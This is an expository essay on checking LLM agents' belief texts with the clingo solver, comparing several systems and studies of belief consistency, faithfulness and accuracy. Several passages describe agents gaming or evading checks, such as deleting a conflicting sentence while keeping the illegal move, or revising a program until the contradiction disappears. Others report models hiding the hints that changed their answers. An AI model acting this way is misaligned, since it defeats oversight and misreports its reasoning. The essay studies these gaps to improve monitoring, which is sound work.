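A minimal core has no superfluous members, but there may be another core with fewer. The documentation page clinguin's *ExplanationBackend*, for a tool that builds user interfaces on top of clingo, has an example that shows this with a small change:

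```
{a(1..4)}.
:- a(1), a(2).
:- a(3).
```

With `a(1)`, `a(3)` and `a(4)` as assumptions, the only minimal core is `a(3)`, which breaks a constraint by itself. If we also assume `a(2)`, the pair `a(1)` and `a(2)` becomes another minimal core. Neither atom can be dropped from the pair, but it is twice the size of the smallest core. A binary search that takes the atoms in numerical order will return the pair because it reaches `a(1)` and `a(2)` before `a(3)`.

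Finding the smallest core generally takes more computation than finding a minimal one. *Computing Smallest MUSes of Quantified Boolean Formulas*, by Niskanen, Mustonen and colleagues, describes both minimal and smallest explanations as hard to compute in various logics, including nonmonotonic ones. Janota and Marques-Silva measured a related difference for corrections, the changes that make a program consistent again. On 95 unsolvable knight's tour puzzles, their three methods for finding any minimal correction succeeded on between 74 and 78 within the time limit, while a method for finding the smallest succeeded on 60. Belief texts are tiny by comparison, so computing the smallest core would probably be practical, but it isn't clear that the agent would benefit much, because two sentences that conflict are about as easy to understand as one that breaks a rule.

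A more important limitation is that the search returns only one core. Kostka and Chudziak's system looks for "the minimal subset" that leads to the inconsistency, but a text can contain several unrelated contradictions. If it has four and the agent repairs one per attempt, three attempts are not enough, even if every repair is correct. To restore consistency at once, the agent would have to change at least one statement in every minimal core. A system could help by computing several cores and explaining them in the same message.

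### The message and the rewrite

In the example, the agent might receive this message:

> You wrote that you are in d2 and that you will move to d3 this turn. These statements conflict because no road joins d2 and d3. Please revise your beliefs.

The core contains only the two beliefs, so whoever writes the message also needs the constraint they break in order to give the reason in the middle. Clingexplaid has a separate option for finding such constraints. In Kostka and Chudziak's system, a language model turns the conflicting elements into natural language, and it could make a mistake here even if clingo and the search work correctly.

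The agent can now pass the check by writing that it will move to d4 this turn, or that it will go to d1 now and to d3 next turn. "I am in d1 and will move to d3 this turn" also passes, because it is consistent with the map even though it is false. Clingo can reject this repair only if the knowledge base includes the agent's location. Less obviously, the agent can evade the check by deleting the sentence about the move and keeping the move itself. It resubmits its whole response, including the action, but clingo tests only the beliefs.

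In this case, the simulation would catch the mistake anyway, since it reports illegal moves with or without a belief text. The check only allows the mistake to be corrected before the agent acts. It is more useful when the agent plans several moves ahead, because the simulation can't reject a move until the agent tries it, and by then the agent might have spent two turns travelling towards a dead end.

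These corrections also take time. If a language model does the translation, a turn that passes the first check takes two model calls, one to write the response and one to translate the beliefs. Each rejection followed by a rewrite adds three more, to explain the conflict, write a new response and translate it. Kostka and Chudziak also say that the computation clingo requires limits their method.

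### Who writes the rules, and who decides?

Other systems that combine a language model with ASP divide the work differently. In *LLM-ARC*, Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024) had the model write a whole program and tests for it. In *Reliable Conversational Agents under ASP Control that Understand Natural Language*, Zeng (2025) used the model only to interpret between the user and a solver that runs the conversation. Ishay and Lee instead let the model judge the solver's output.

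| System | Who writes the rules | What the feedback contains | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kostka and Chudziak | preset constraints, plus rules from the translation | one minimal conflict, in English | not specified after the third attempt |
| Kalyanpur and colleagues | the model | code errors, failed tests and the rules behind a result | the solver, which evaluates the conclusion |
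| Zeng | the designer | a question or answer for the user | the solver, which chooses the next step |
| Ishay and Lee | the model | clingo's output | the model, which accepts or revises |

LLM-ARC worked on FOLIO, a collection of short logic problems in English where the task is to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises. GPT-4 Turbo translated the premises into ASP and wrote tests of its own translation. A test might add a few facts and require either that a statement hold in every answer set, in at least one or in none, or that the program become contradictory. Clingo ran the tests and the model revised its work, for up to four rounds.

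To explain why the program implied a statement, the system added the statement's negation and looked for a minimal set of rules that produced a contradiction. This resembles the core search in the city example, but the purpose is different. Kostka and Chudziak's agent uses an explanation to change its beliefs, while the model in LLM-ARC uses it to correct its translation, because the premises are given. An agent that receives a conflict may need to do either, since the error can be in its text or in the translation. If it is told only to change its beliefs, it will alter a correct text when the translation was wrong.

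With eight worked examples in the prompt, the tests raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.2%, and a version trained on records of successful corrections reached 88.3%. But since the same model wrote the rules and the tests, it could misread a premise and then write a test that confirmed the misreading. Kalyanpur and colleagues acknowledge that passing every test does not guarantee a correct translation. Preset constraints are safer in this respect, because a model that misreads the map can't alter the road facts if the system keeps those facts out of the translation.

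In LLM-ARC, repeated correction raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but the gains levelled off after two retries. In roughly a third of the types of failure where the final answer was wrong and some tests still failed, the model had changed neither the program nor the tests from one round to the next. LLM-ARC used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, and current ones probably make better use of such feedback. Still, a limit of three attempts looks reasonable. Before running clingo again, a system could at least check that the agent has changed one of the conflicting statements.

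Zeng's restaurant assistant, AutoConcierge, gives the language model much less freedom. The designer fixes the allowed predicates and values in advance, and GPT-4 has to translate the user's words into them. When a user wants to pay "less than fifteen dollars", the model records the price range as "cheap". An ASP program then checks whether the request is consistent and whether it includes a cuisine, a price range and a customer rating. If one is missing, the program selects it as the next item to request, and a language model phrases the question.

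Kostka and Chudziak don't describe this test for missing information. A food agent that writes nothing about d4 passes their consistency check, because leaving out a fact doesn't create a contradiction. A check modelled on Zeng's could require the agent to state, or find out, how much food d4 has before it chooses where to go. The solver's control is limited in Zeng's work too. In a second program, which chats about films and books, the solver selects the next topic, but GPT-4 supplies the plot details, and no rule checks whether they are true.

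In Ishay and Lee's system, the model writes the program, reads clingo's output and replies either "UPDATE", with a revised program, or "PASS". This suits problems for which nobody has written rules, and it lets the model discard a result that makes no sense because of a mistake in the code. It would work less well for a consistency check, because a model convinced of a false belief could keep revising the program until the contradiction disappeared, and then reply "PASS".

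Kostka and Chudziak's agents can't overrule clingo in this way during the first three attempts, but Kostka and Chudziak don't say what happens if the last one fails. If the agent may then act on its inconsistent beliefs, the check is only advice that the model can ignore. If the agent loses its turn instead, a mistranslation of a sound plan can leave a district without food.

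## Which errors does the check catch, and which does it miss?

Some errors that clingo reports are translation mistakes, and some false beliefs pass because they break no rule. Kostka and Chudziak don't list the errors clingo found in their runs, so the city examples below come from the simulation's rules and the definition of ASP.

### Faults of the translation

A translation error can make clingo reject a belief even when the agent's English sentence is true. Suppose the agent writes "District 2 is at 95% health" and the translator produces `health(d2,95%).` In ASP a percent sign starts a comment, so clingo ignores the rest of the line, including the closing bracket, and reports a syntax error. Similarly, if the agent writes "I am in D2" and the translator copies the capital letter into `at(D2,0).`, clingo treats D2 as a variable and rejects it as unsafe.

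The system should send these errors back to the translator, as LLM-ARC did with its code errors, and show the agent only real conflicts. Otherwise the agent might replace a true statement about its location with a false one.

Clingo also accepts many faulty programs. If the translator writes `location(d2,0)` where the background rules use `at(d2,0)`, the program runs, but the constraints on `at` don't apply to `location`, so the check passes.

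### Contradictions that clingo finds

A statement and its explicit denial, such as `shortage(d3)` and `-shortage(d3)`, conflict in any ASP program. Two locations at once do not. Given only the facts

```
at(d2,0).  at(d4,0).
```

clingo returns an answer set that contains both. Any reader knows that an agent can't be in two districts at the same time, but to clingo `at` is just a name with two arguments. It could equally mean "is adjacent to", and then both facts could be true. The conflict exists only if somebody has written the constraint

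```
:- at(A,T), at(B,T), A != B.
```

The designer needs a similar constraint for everything that can have only one value at a time, including each agent's load and each district's stock and health. The location constraint must also distinguish between agents. If the agent writes "I am in d2 and the medical agent is in d4" and the translator produces the two facts above, clingo reports a contradiction even though the statements are consistent. The designer can prevent this false alarm by adding the agent's name to each fact, as in `at(food,d2,0)` and `at(medic,d4,0)`, and requiring one location per agent.

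Clingo can also find plans that break the rules of the world. The last section had a move between districts with no road. Arithmetic works too. Suppose the food agent has 30 units and plans to leave 20 in d2 and 20 in d4 before it returns to the depot:

```
carries(food,30).  gives(d2,20).  gives(d4,20).
:- carries(food,N), #sum{ X,D : gives(D,X) } > N.
```

The `#sum` adds the planned deliveries to get 40, which is more than 30, so there is no answer set. The D inside the braces is easy to forget, but it is necessary because Clingo sums over a set. Without D, the two deliveries of 20 would be the same element and count once, so the total would be 20 and the impossible plan would pass.

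### Beliefs that are wrong but consistent

Suppose the food agent can see only the stock of the district it is in. It saw 30 units of food in d2 on turn 2, went back to the depot on turn 3, and is in d3 on turn 4. It has never visited d4. The table shows four errors it could make. The log records what the agent has observed.

| Belief text on turn 4 | Error | Beliefs and map only | With the log added |
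|---|---|---|---|
| "d3 has 20 units of food", though the agent has just seen that it has none | false | passes | conflict |
| "d2 has 30 units of food" | out of date | passes | conflict, given a rule for consumption |
| "d4 has 40 units of food" | no observation supports it | passes | passes, unless a constraint demands a source |
| no mention of d3's empty food store | left out | passes | passes, unless a constraint demands a mention |

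The following program finds the out-of-date belief:

```
% from the log
observed(d2,food,30,2).

% rules of the world
turn(1..7).
stock(D,R,X,T) :- observed(D,R,X,T).
stock(D,R,X-10,T+1) :- stock(D,R,X,T), X >= 10,
                       turn(T+1), not delivered(D,R,T).
:- stock(D,R,X,T), stock(D,R,Y,T), X != Y.

% from the belief text
stock(d2,food,30,4).
```

The third rule lowers the stock by 10 each turn unless a delivery is on record. It derives 20 units for turn 3 and 10 for turn 4, and the constraint then rules out the agent's figure of 30. If only the belief text is open to revision, the minimal core contains just the outdated belief.

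The condition `not delivered(D,R,T)` is safe when the food agent reasons about food, because no other agent delivers it. The medical agent may have no information that food has arrived in d2, so the same rule could raise a false alarm about the medical agent's beliefs unless the log also includes the other agents' messages. Kostka and Chudziak don't say whether the agent's knowledge base contains past observations. If it does, their system may catch some of these errors.

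Language model agents can make mistakes by relying on out-of-date notes. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had two small Qwen models archive files while leaving locked ones alone. A background job occasionally switched a file's lock and announced which file it had switched, but not whether the file was now locked. In one test, the job locked a file after the model's last note had correctly recorded it as unlocked. When Qwen3-8B had to act without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases if it could see its old notes and in 10 if it couldn't. With both fresh reasoning and the notes, it moved the file in 21. A simple program that replays the log recovers every lock exactly, so a solver with the log could have flagged each of these notes, although Mouseli and Moayedi did not test that.

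Unsupported beliefs need a different kind of rule. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, define a belief as a commitment based on evidence, and argue that systems should record what evidence led to each change and how reliable its source was. They also warn that a claim can look like the view of several independent agents when they are only repeating one another. ASP is well suited to this problem:

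```
backed(A,S) :- saw(A,S).
backed(A,S) :- told(B,A,S), backed(B,S).
:- believes(A,S), not backed(A,S).
```

A statement is backed for an agent if the agent saw it, or heard it from another agent for whom it was backed. Suppose the food agent believes that d4 is well stocked because the medical agent said so, and the medical agent heard it from the food agent. ASP derives nothing from this circle, so the statement is backed for neither agent and the constraint rejects the belief.

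This constraint would also forbid guesses, and an agent that has never seen d4 has to guess. If the belief text has labels like those in Agent-BRACE, a designer could apply the constraint only to claims that the agent labels "confirmed".

Adding the log doesn't fix omissions by itself. If the log shows that d3 has no food, the answer set will contain that fact, but the belief text that the agent reads before it acts can still omit it. The designer would have to add a constraint that the text mention every shortage in the log.

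*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common detectable errors are, though in poker. Before each decision, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed for a call to pay off, the rule it was applying, and its decision. In one case it estimated a 42% chance where it needed 16.7%, stated a rule that required it to raise, and then called. Of the 653 wrong decisions with all four lines readable, 33.4% contradicted the model's own figures and rule, and a solver could find all of these. Another 37.8% came from estimates that were off by more than 15 percentage points, which a solver can't detect without an independent calculation. The rest were borderline decisions. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, contradictions made up only 8% of the errors, so the share that logic can catch depends heavily on the model.

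### A language model as the checker

In *Beyond Memory* (October 2026), Luo, Jiang and colleagues tested belief checking on a much larger scale than Kostka and Chudziak did, but with a language model instead of a solver. In their framework, Progression of States, the agent keeps a structured text of its beliefs. The text lists the relevant things, their states in plain English and the relations between them, with a source and a degree of confidence. It also lists gaps, which are things the agent still has to find out or achieve.

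After each action, the agent drafts an update to its beliefs, and the "Belief Sentinel", another call to the same language model, checks what has changed. It looks for internal inconsistency, such as a microwave described as both open and closed, and for external inconsistency, where a belief contradicts the latest observation or earlier evidence. In the city example, the first corresponds to checking the beliefs alone, and the second to checking them against the log. The agent weighs the Sentinel's objections against the evidence and revises the draft before it acts again.

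The researchers used four benchmarks:

- ALFWorld has 134 household tasks in a text world, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere.
- LOCA-Bench has 525 office and data tasks, with descriptions of up to 256,000 tokens.
- RCA-100 has 103 failures in software services, and the agent has to identify both the faulty component and the type of fault.
- ClinDiag has medical cases, of which they used 604.

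They compared the framework with five other ways of managing an agent's memory, using three models, and it came first in all twelve comparisons. These are the success rates in percent for one of the models, Qwen3.7-Plus:

| Benchmark | Best other method | Progression of States | Same, without consistency validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 72.4 | 88.8 | 73.9 |
| LOCA-Bench | 52.6 | 56.4 | 44.6 |
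| RCA-100 | 28.2 | 38.8 | 31.1 |
| ClinDiag | 41.9 | 45.0 | 44.5 |

Removing validation lowered the scores of the other two models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, by about 2 points on ALFWorld, 7 and 8 on LOCA-Bench, 3 and 2 on RCA-100, and less than 1 on ClinDiag. Some of these differences are tiny, such as the 2 points on ALFWorld, which amount to three tasks.

On LOCA-Bench, the framework without validation did worse than the best other method with all three models, and about as well as an agent that saw its full history. The written beliefs seem to have helped little on these tasks unless they were checked. In the bomb-defusal experiment described earlier, however, written beliefs made teams faster even without a check.

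The experiment does not show how much a solver would contribute, because removing validation removed both the internal and the external check. A solver that sees only the beliefs can replace only the internal one. Luo, Jiang and colleagues also measured how the Sentinel affected success, but not how often its objections were correct.

A solver would take less compute than the Sentinel and be more thorough. On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, the Sentinel used about 822,000 tokens per case, nearly half the total. It audited recent changes at every step but ran a global audit only every eighth step, or every 32nd on LOCA-Bench. Clingo checks all the beliefs together each time and finds every conflict that follows from its rules.

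But a solver would lack the Sentinel's general knowledge. Nobody had to give the Sentinel a constraint saying that a microwave can't be both open and closed. The Sentinel can also judge whether evidence supports an inference, such as whether slow requests and heavy memory clean-up point to a memory fault. Clingo could do this only if somebody had written rules for diagnosing software. A sensible system might use clingo for locations, loads and stocks, and a language model for the rest.

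Neither would help much when the agent lacks knowledge. Luo, Jiang and colleagues found that in many of the wrong diagnoses on ClinDiag, the agent had the correct information but lacked the medical knowledge to interpret it. The Sentinel is the same model, so it probably lacked that knowledge too, which may be why validation added so little there.

### Consistent beliefs that lead nowhere

An agent's beliefs can be consistent, and even true, without getting it any closer to its goal. Imagine a food agent that keeps going back and forth between d1 and d2, each time planning to top up its load before it sets off for d4. Every belief text is accurate, and d4 starves. Luo, Jiang and colleagues call this "Belief Trapping" and detect it with a health score computed over the last eight updates:

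H = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of gaps open at the start of that period that stay open throughout it. The framework computes P separately for things to find out and things to achieve, and uses the higher value. S is the share of updates without progress, and R measures how often the relevant beliefs repeat. If d4 needs food throughout and no update makes progress, P and S are both 1 and H is 0. If the gap stays open but every update makes progress and the beliefs don't repeat, S and R are 0 and H is 1. The framework intervenes when H is 0.25 or less. An agent in the city has only seven turns, so it would need a shorter period.

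In one RCA-100 case, Kimi-K3 kept searching logs without finding out whether an inventory service was slow because of its database or its own processing. The framework detected the stall and prompted the agent to stop repeating itself and look for evidence that would separate the two explanations. The agent eventually checked processor activity and reached the correct diagnosis. The framework detected at least one such stall in 74% of Kimi-K3's RCA-100 cases and 53% of GLM-5.3's.

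Removing this part of the framework lowered scores on ClinDiag by 2.6 to 4.0 points, while removing consistency validation lowered them by less than 1 point. In medical diagnosis, getting stuck apparently hurt performance more than inconsistency did. A solver that receives one belief text at a time can't detect that an agent is stuck. It would also need the earlier texts and a rule for what counts as progress.

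### When the text does not drive the action

The check also misses cases where the belief text is consistent and true but the agent acts on something else. This is the check's most serious gap for anyone who reads the text to understand the agent.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, studied this with a version of twenty questions. A model secretly chose one of ten numbers or ten things and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers asked the model which item it had chosen, but only in a copy of the conversation, so the question never appeared in the original. With numbers, GPT-4o named a different one from the turn before in 43% of turns, and changed its choice at least once in every game. A second model checked GPT-4o's answers for contradictions and found none. With things, GPT-4o changed its choice in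 23% of turns, and the second model again found none.

In ASP terms, the answers were consistent with several answer sets, and the model moved between them. If every answer so far fits both a polar bear and a panda, switching from one to the other creates no contradiction.

The model had not written a choice down, so it may have picked an item afresh each time it had to name one, rather than holding a hidden belief that changed. The choice became stable when the researchers put it into the conversation. This is an argument for belief texts, but it also means that anything an agent leaves out of its text may be less settled than it appears.

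Luo, Xu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, in two ways. One reduced the share of games with contradictory answers from 100% to 14%, but the model still changed its choice in 32% of turns, down from 37%. The other reduced changes of choice to 14% of turns but left contradictory answers in every game. Consistent answers and a stable choice therefore seem to be separate properties.

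Other experiments test whether models mention what influenced them. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by type of hint, from only 35.5% for a claim that the model had given this answer before to 53.9% for a professor's opinion.

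The figures depend on the method. Young measured an overall rate of 69.7% with the main judge and 82.6% with a second procedure. Young's experiment followed a 2025 one by Chen and colleagues, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because the hints were more explicit. There is no standard measure for current models, and according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of such tests.

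The same could happen in the city. Suppose the security agent writes that everyone agrees d2 should come first, and the food agent goes to d2 for that reason. If the food agent's belief text mentions only that d2 is low on food, the text is true and consistent but omits why the agent went there.

Modern models also reason privately before they respond, and the response may disclose less than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the private reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. A belief text in Kostka and Chudziak's format is part of the visible response, so a solver would check the less informative of the two.

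Other results are more encouraging. In Wang's poker games, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its stated decision only 0.7% of the time. A cruder method, which guessed the decision from phrases in the reasoning, had put the rate at 26.4%, mostly because it counted options the model had considered and dropped as decisions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of the beliefs that predict their choices, especially for the most capable models.

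Models usually do what they say they will do, but this doesn't show that they act because of what they say they believe. Okcu and colleagues tracked a model's preferred move while it reasoned about a grid with a key and a locked door. Its preference changed 682 times at points where they had also questioned it about its situation. Any of its answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these changes.

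### Changing a belief to see whether the action follows

An agent can pass the check by editing only its text. For example, it can delete the sentence about an impossible move and attempt the move anyway. The check could even make the text a less accurate record of what guides the agent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that someone can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent as probabilities. If an agent is acting on two incompatible assumptions, an accurate text will contain both, and the solver will reject it.

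An experimenter can test whether a written belief affects the agent's action by changing the belief and seeing whether the action changes too. Suppose a food agent at the depot writes that d2 has 40 units of food and d3 has 10, and then moves to d3. The experimenter swaps the two numbers, leaves the rest of the response unchanged, and has the model choose its action again. If it now moves to d2, the written numbers affected its choice. If it still moves to d3, it may have used the original observation, which is still in its prompt, or chosen d3 for another reason. The experimenter should also try rewording the belief without changing its meaning and, separately, changing an irrelevant belief, neither of which should affect the action. Each version needs many runs because models' choices vary.

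*Project Ariadne* (2026) turns this idea into a general audit. It alters one step in an agent's reasoning, lets the agent continue from there, and scores how much the final answer changes. If the answer hardly changes, the agent did not depend on that step.

Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second choice of move was the right one. The model switched to that move every time when its confidence in its original choice was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when its confidence was 95% or more. Adding a neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases. This shows that text can control the action, but the added sentence named a move, whereas a belief text is supposed to affect the action by describing the world.

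Mouseli and Moayedi gave two file-moving models reasoning written for a history that differed from their own in the state of one lock. The models acted on that reasoning even though their own history, still in the prompt, contradicted it. So for these two models, a written statement about the world drove the action. Correcting such a statement should therefore correct the action too, but a false statement that passes the check can do real harm.

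The result comes from two small models, and *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, so the effect might be stronger in current models. But the models in the lock experiment did not benefit in the same way when an accurate table of every file's state replaced their own reasoning, so a correct list of facts may not be enough if the model hasn't worked through it. An action can also depend on both the text and something it omits, like the hints in Young's experiment.

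Kostka and Chudziak report no test of this kind, but their design would make a simple one easy. The agent resubmits its action along with its beliefs, so one could use a log of the runs to compare the action before and after each correction. If the actions rarely changed, the check mostly affected what the agents wrote, not what they did. Frequent changes could still be the effect of any request to try again. To rule that out, one could send some agents a request to rewrite that doesn't mention the conflict.

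## Does checking beliefs make agents do better?

Nobody has yet shown that checking beliefs makes agents do better. In the only direct trial, the checked belief text helped one model, hurt another and made little difference to the best ones. The trial's design also makes it impossible to separate the effect of checking the beliefs from the effect of writing them down. In related experiments, checking with a solver made models' answers far more consistent but only slightly more accurate. Accuracy rose sharply where the solver computed the answer itself, which a consistency check does not do.

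### The city experiment

Kostka and Chudziak ran their simulation in four configurations. In the first, agents wrote only a message and an action. The second added written beliefs about the other agents, the third added a belief text that clingo checked, and the fourth added both. The researchers tested five models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each agent had seven turns, so a trial had up to 21 actions.

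The paper presents the median score for each model and configuration as a bar in a chart, without a table of values, and describes the pattern in words:

| Model | Final health | Effect of the added sections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | high in every configuration, with narrow intervals | little |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | high, with intervals that largely overlap GPT-4o's | none singled out |
| GPT-4o-mini | mostly between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo | scores fluctuated |
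| GPT-3.5-Turbo | low in every configuration | improved with both sections |
| Llama 3.1 8B | varied considerably | best with beliefs about others alone, worse when the checked belief text was added |

GPT-4o may have had little room to improve. An agent that travels round the ring and makes one delivery in each district uses six of its seven turns, three to move and three to deliver. If GPT-4o's agents already planned about this well, a check could hardly raise their score. Weaker agents had more to gain, since an agent that wastes two turns can't deliver to every district.

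Kostka and Chudziak attribute the losses to "cognitive load", meaning that a small model has less capacity left for the task when it also has to reason about its colleagues and write down its own beliefs. This is plausible for Llama 3.1 8B, but they didn't measure it. Llama may also have written beliefs that were harder to translate, which would have made clingo reject sound plans more often. They report that the more capable models were better at writing consistent beliefs.

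The error bars are bootstrapped 95% intervals. To compute one, the researcher repeatedly draws a random sample from the trials, in which the same trial can appear more than once, and takes the sample's median. The interval covers the middle 95% of these medians. Its reliability depends on the number of trials, which the paper gives only as "multiple". With five trials, for example, every resampled median would be one of the five observed scores. There are 20 combinations of model and configuration, so a few would probably rise or fall by chance. Kostka and Chudziak ran no significance tests and recommend them for future work.

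### What the comparison leaves out

The experiment never had agents write a belief text without checking it, although writing alone can help, as it did in the bomb-defusal experiment. The check also brings extra attempts, which might help whatever the feedback. Three comparisons would separate these effects:

| Comparison | Effect it would isolate |
|---|---|
| no belief text, or an unchecked one | writing beliefs down |
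| an unchecked belief text, or one followed by a general request to reconsider | another attempt |
| a general request to reconsider, or clingo's explanation of a conflict | the check |

Kostka and Chudziak compared only agents with no belief text and agents with the full check, so the effects of writing beliefs and checking them could have offset each other. Writing might have helped Llama 3.1 8B while false alarms from the check hurt it more, or writing might have hurt it while the check prevented an even larger drop.

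The paper doesn't report how many belief texts clingo rejected, how many of those rejections were correct, or how many texts still failed after the third attempt. If one belief text in twenty contained a real contradiction, a trial of 21 actions would have about one, so even a perfect check could directly improve only about one action per trial. Some of these contradictions would have led to illegal moves, which the simulation reports anyway.

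All five models also date from 2024 or earlier, although Kostka and Chudziak presented the study at a conference in November 2025. Nobody appears to have rerun the simulation on current models. These would probably contradict themselves less often, so the check would have fewer contradictions to find, but their translations would probably be better too, which should reduce false alarms.

The follow-up paper, *Explainable Belief Harmonization under Dynamic Epistemic Partitions* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026), does not use language models. It uses clingo to check the numerical beliefs of sensors that can lose the ability to tell some situations apart. For example, a camera might give a wet road a probability of 0.7 and an icy one 0.3. If rain then makes the two look the same to the camera, the framework requires it to give them equal probabilities. Clingo identifies the pair that breaks this rule,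 and a Python program replaces both numbers with their average, 0.5.

In a test of 100 random changes to what the sensors could distinguish, clingo found 673 violations and traced each one to a distinction that a sensor had just lost. Kostka and Chudziak had already proved that every violation must have this cause if the initial beliefs obey the rule, so the test mainly confirms that the code works. It still shows that clingo is reliable when beliefs are written in a formal language, so any errors in the city experiment are much more likely to come from the belief texts, the translation or the background rules than from clingo.

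The sensors are also much easier to correct than the city's agents. Kostka and Chudziak prove that averaging is the only repair that obeys the rule and leaves the total probability of each group of indistinguishable conditions unchanged. When a food agent's location conflicts with its plan, no formula determines which to change.

### Better beliefs and better actions

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested two features, separately and together, that resemble the parts of the city experiment. One group of agents could query a program for what was known about the current state. A second group had a program that checked whether each action was valid before they took it and prompted them to plan again if it was not. A third group had both features and a fourth had neither. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and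 the tasks came from three text games about household chores, school science experiments, and finding objects in a grid.

The researchers wrote the belief program by hand. If a mug could be in any of four places, the program gave each a probability of 1/4. When the agent found the first place empty, the program set its probability to 0 and raised the other three to 1/3. The beliefs were therefore accurate, unlike many that a language model writes for itself.

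Agents with both programs did better than agents with neither in every case. For Llama 3.1 8B on household chores, each program helped alone, and the two together helped more. The check alone made no difference for Qwen3-14B in one of the science settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could already do most of the chores and experiments, so the belief program only made it slightly faster. In the grid game, where Claude had more to learn, the belief program helped substantially, but the check made little difference because Claude rarely attempted an invalid action.

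This last result counts against a check that mostly finds illegal moves, because the check will seldom change what a newer model does if the model seldom attempts them. A consistency check can also find contradictions that don't lead to an illegal move, but Kumar and colleagues did not test for those.

Part of the gain from beliefs came from extra knowledge in the belief program. In one task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that was in the garbage can. With only the action check, it used up its turns searching cupboards and drawers, where the game never puts eggs. With the belief program added, it received a list of possible places and eventually found the egg. A belief text written by the agent would not have contained that list. Kumar and colleagues also tried a program that recorded only what the agent had already seen. It helped in some settings, but consistently less than the full belief program,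 which also listed where unseen objects might be.

Even correct beliefs may not help a model that ignores them. Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They gave models a description of what each player knew and believed. In the hardest position, a partner's hint seemed to mean that the player should play a card at once, but the right move was to wait. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a weak model, made the right move 80% of the time with a correct description, 10% with no description, 12.5% with an outdated one, and 4% with a false one.

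The stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right move only about 20% of the time, whichever description it saw. When a program used the beliefs to rank the possible moves and the model had to choose from the top three, it chose correctly every time. A random shortlist worked much less well across the six test positions, so the ranking mattered as well as the restriction. But Llama 3.1 70B, which chose correctly without a list, overrode the correct recommendation in 90% of trials when it saw the ranked list and was free to ignore it.

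In another test, Llama was right in all ten trials with a correct description, six of ten with none and four of ten with a misleading one. The two-trial difference between no description and a misleading one could easily be chance, although Sun and colleagues conclude that misleading beliefs are worse than none. They give a p-value of 0.011, but that fits the difference between correct and misleading descriptions.

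Clingo's corrections in the city reach the agent as text, so the agent may respond to them as unpredictably as these models did. In Okcu and colleagues' grid-world experiments, too, information about the state and the value of each action was often more reliable than the model's behaviour, so better beliefs will not necessarily lead to better actions.

### More consistent, slightly more accurate

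*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) is the closest experiment that isolates a solver's check on a model's statements, though it involves no agents and no ASP. Its benchmark has 390 "case files", each a set of facts and rules about a situation such as a meeting schedule or a medical diagnosis. A model reads a case file and answers roughly five related questions about it. For each question, the model decides whether the case file entails a statement, contradicts it, or leaves it unknown.

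Suppose a model says that two meetings may overlap, and later that the room's capacity is never exceeded. Each answer may look reasonable alone, but the answers contradict each other if the room is too small for both meetings. The system translates each answer into a formal commitment and uses a solver to test whether it is consistent with the premises and the earlier answers. It uses a SAT solver for statements that are simply true or false and an SMT solver for those that involve numbers. These solvers follow ordinary logic, so unlike in ASP, removing a commitment can never create a new conflict.

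When the solver finds a conflict, it returns an unsatisfiable core. The model receives the core and proposes a repair, which may change the current answer, weaken its formal version or withdraw earlier answers. The system prefers repairs that withdraw the fewest earlier answers and, among those, ones that keep the current answer. After two failed attempts, it changes the current answer to "unknown".

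The main results for DeepSeek-R1 are below. A bundle is the answers to one set of questions, and it counts as consistent if its commitments and the premises can all be true at once.

| Method | Accuracy | Consistent bundles | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct answers | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| step-by-step reasoning | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.16 |
| majority vote of 20 samples | 0.86 | 0.63 | 2.75 |
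| solver check only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| solver check and repair | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.55 |

Check and repair raised accuracy by 5 points and consistency by 38. Step-by-step reasoning without a solver was almost as accurate, and majority voting was slightly more accurate but cost more. The methods ranked in the same order for the other four models in the main comparison. The solver was, however, by far the best way to remove contradictions.

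The large gap between the two gains is not surprising. If a model wrongly answers "entailed" where the truth is "contradicted", changing the answer to "unknown" can remove the conflict without making the answer right. An average over five models shows how much each part of the method added:

| Version | Accuracy | Consistent bundles |
|---|---|---|
| no solver | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| check, with conflicting answers changed to "unknown" | 0.78 | 0.84 |
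| check, then a retry without the core | 0.79 | 0.88 |
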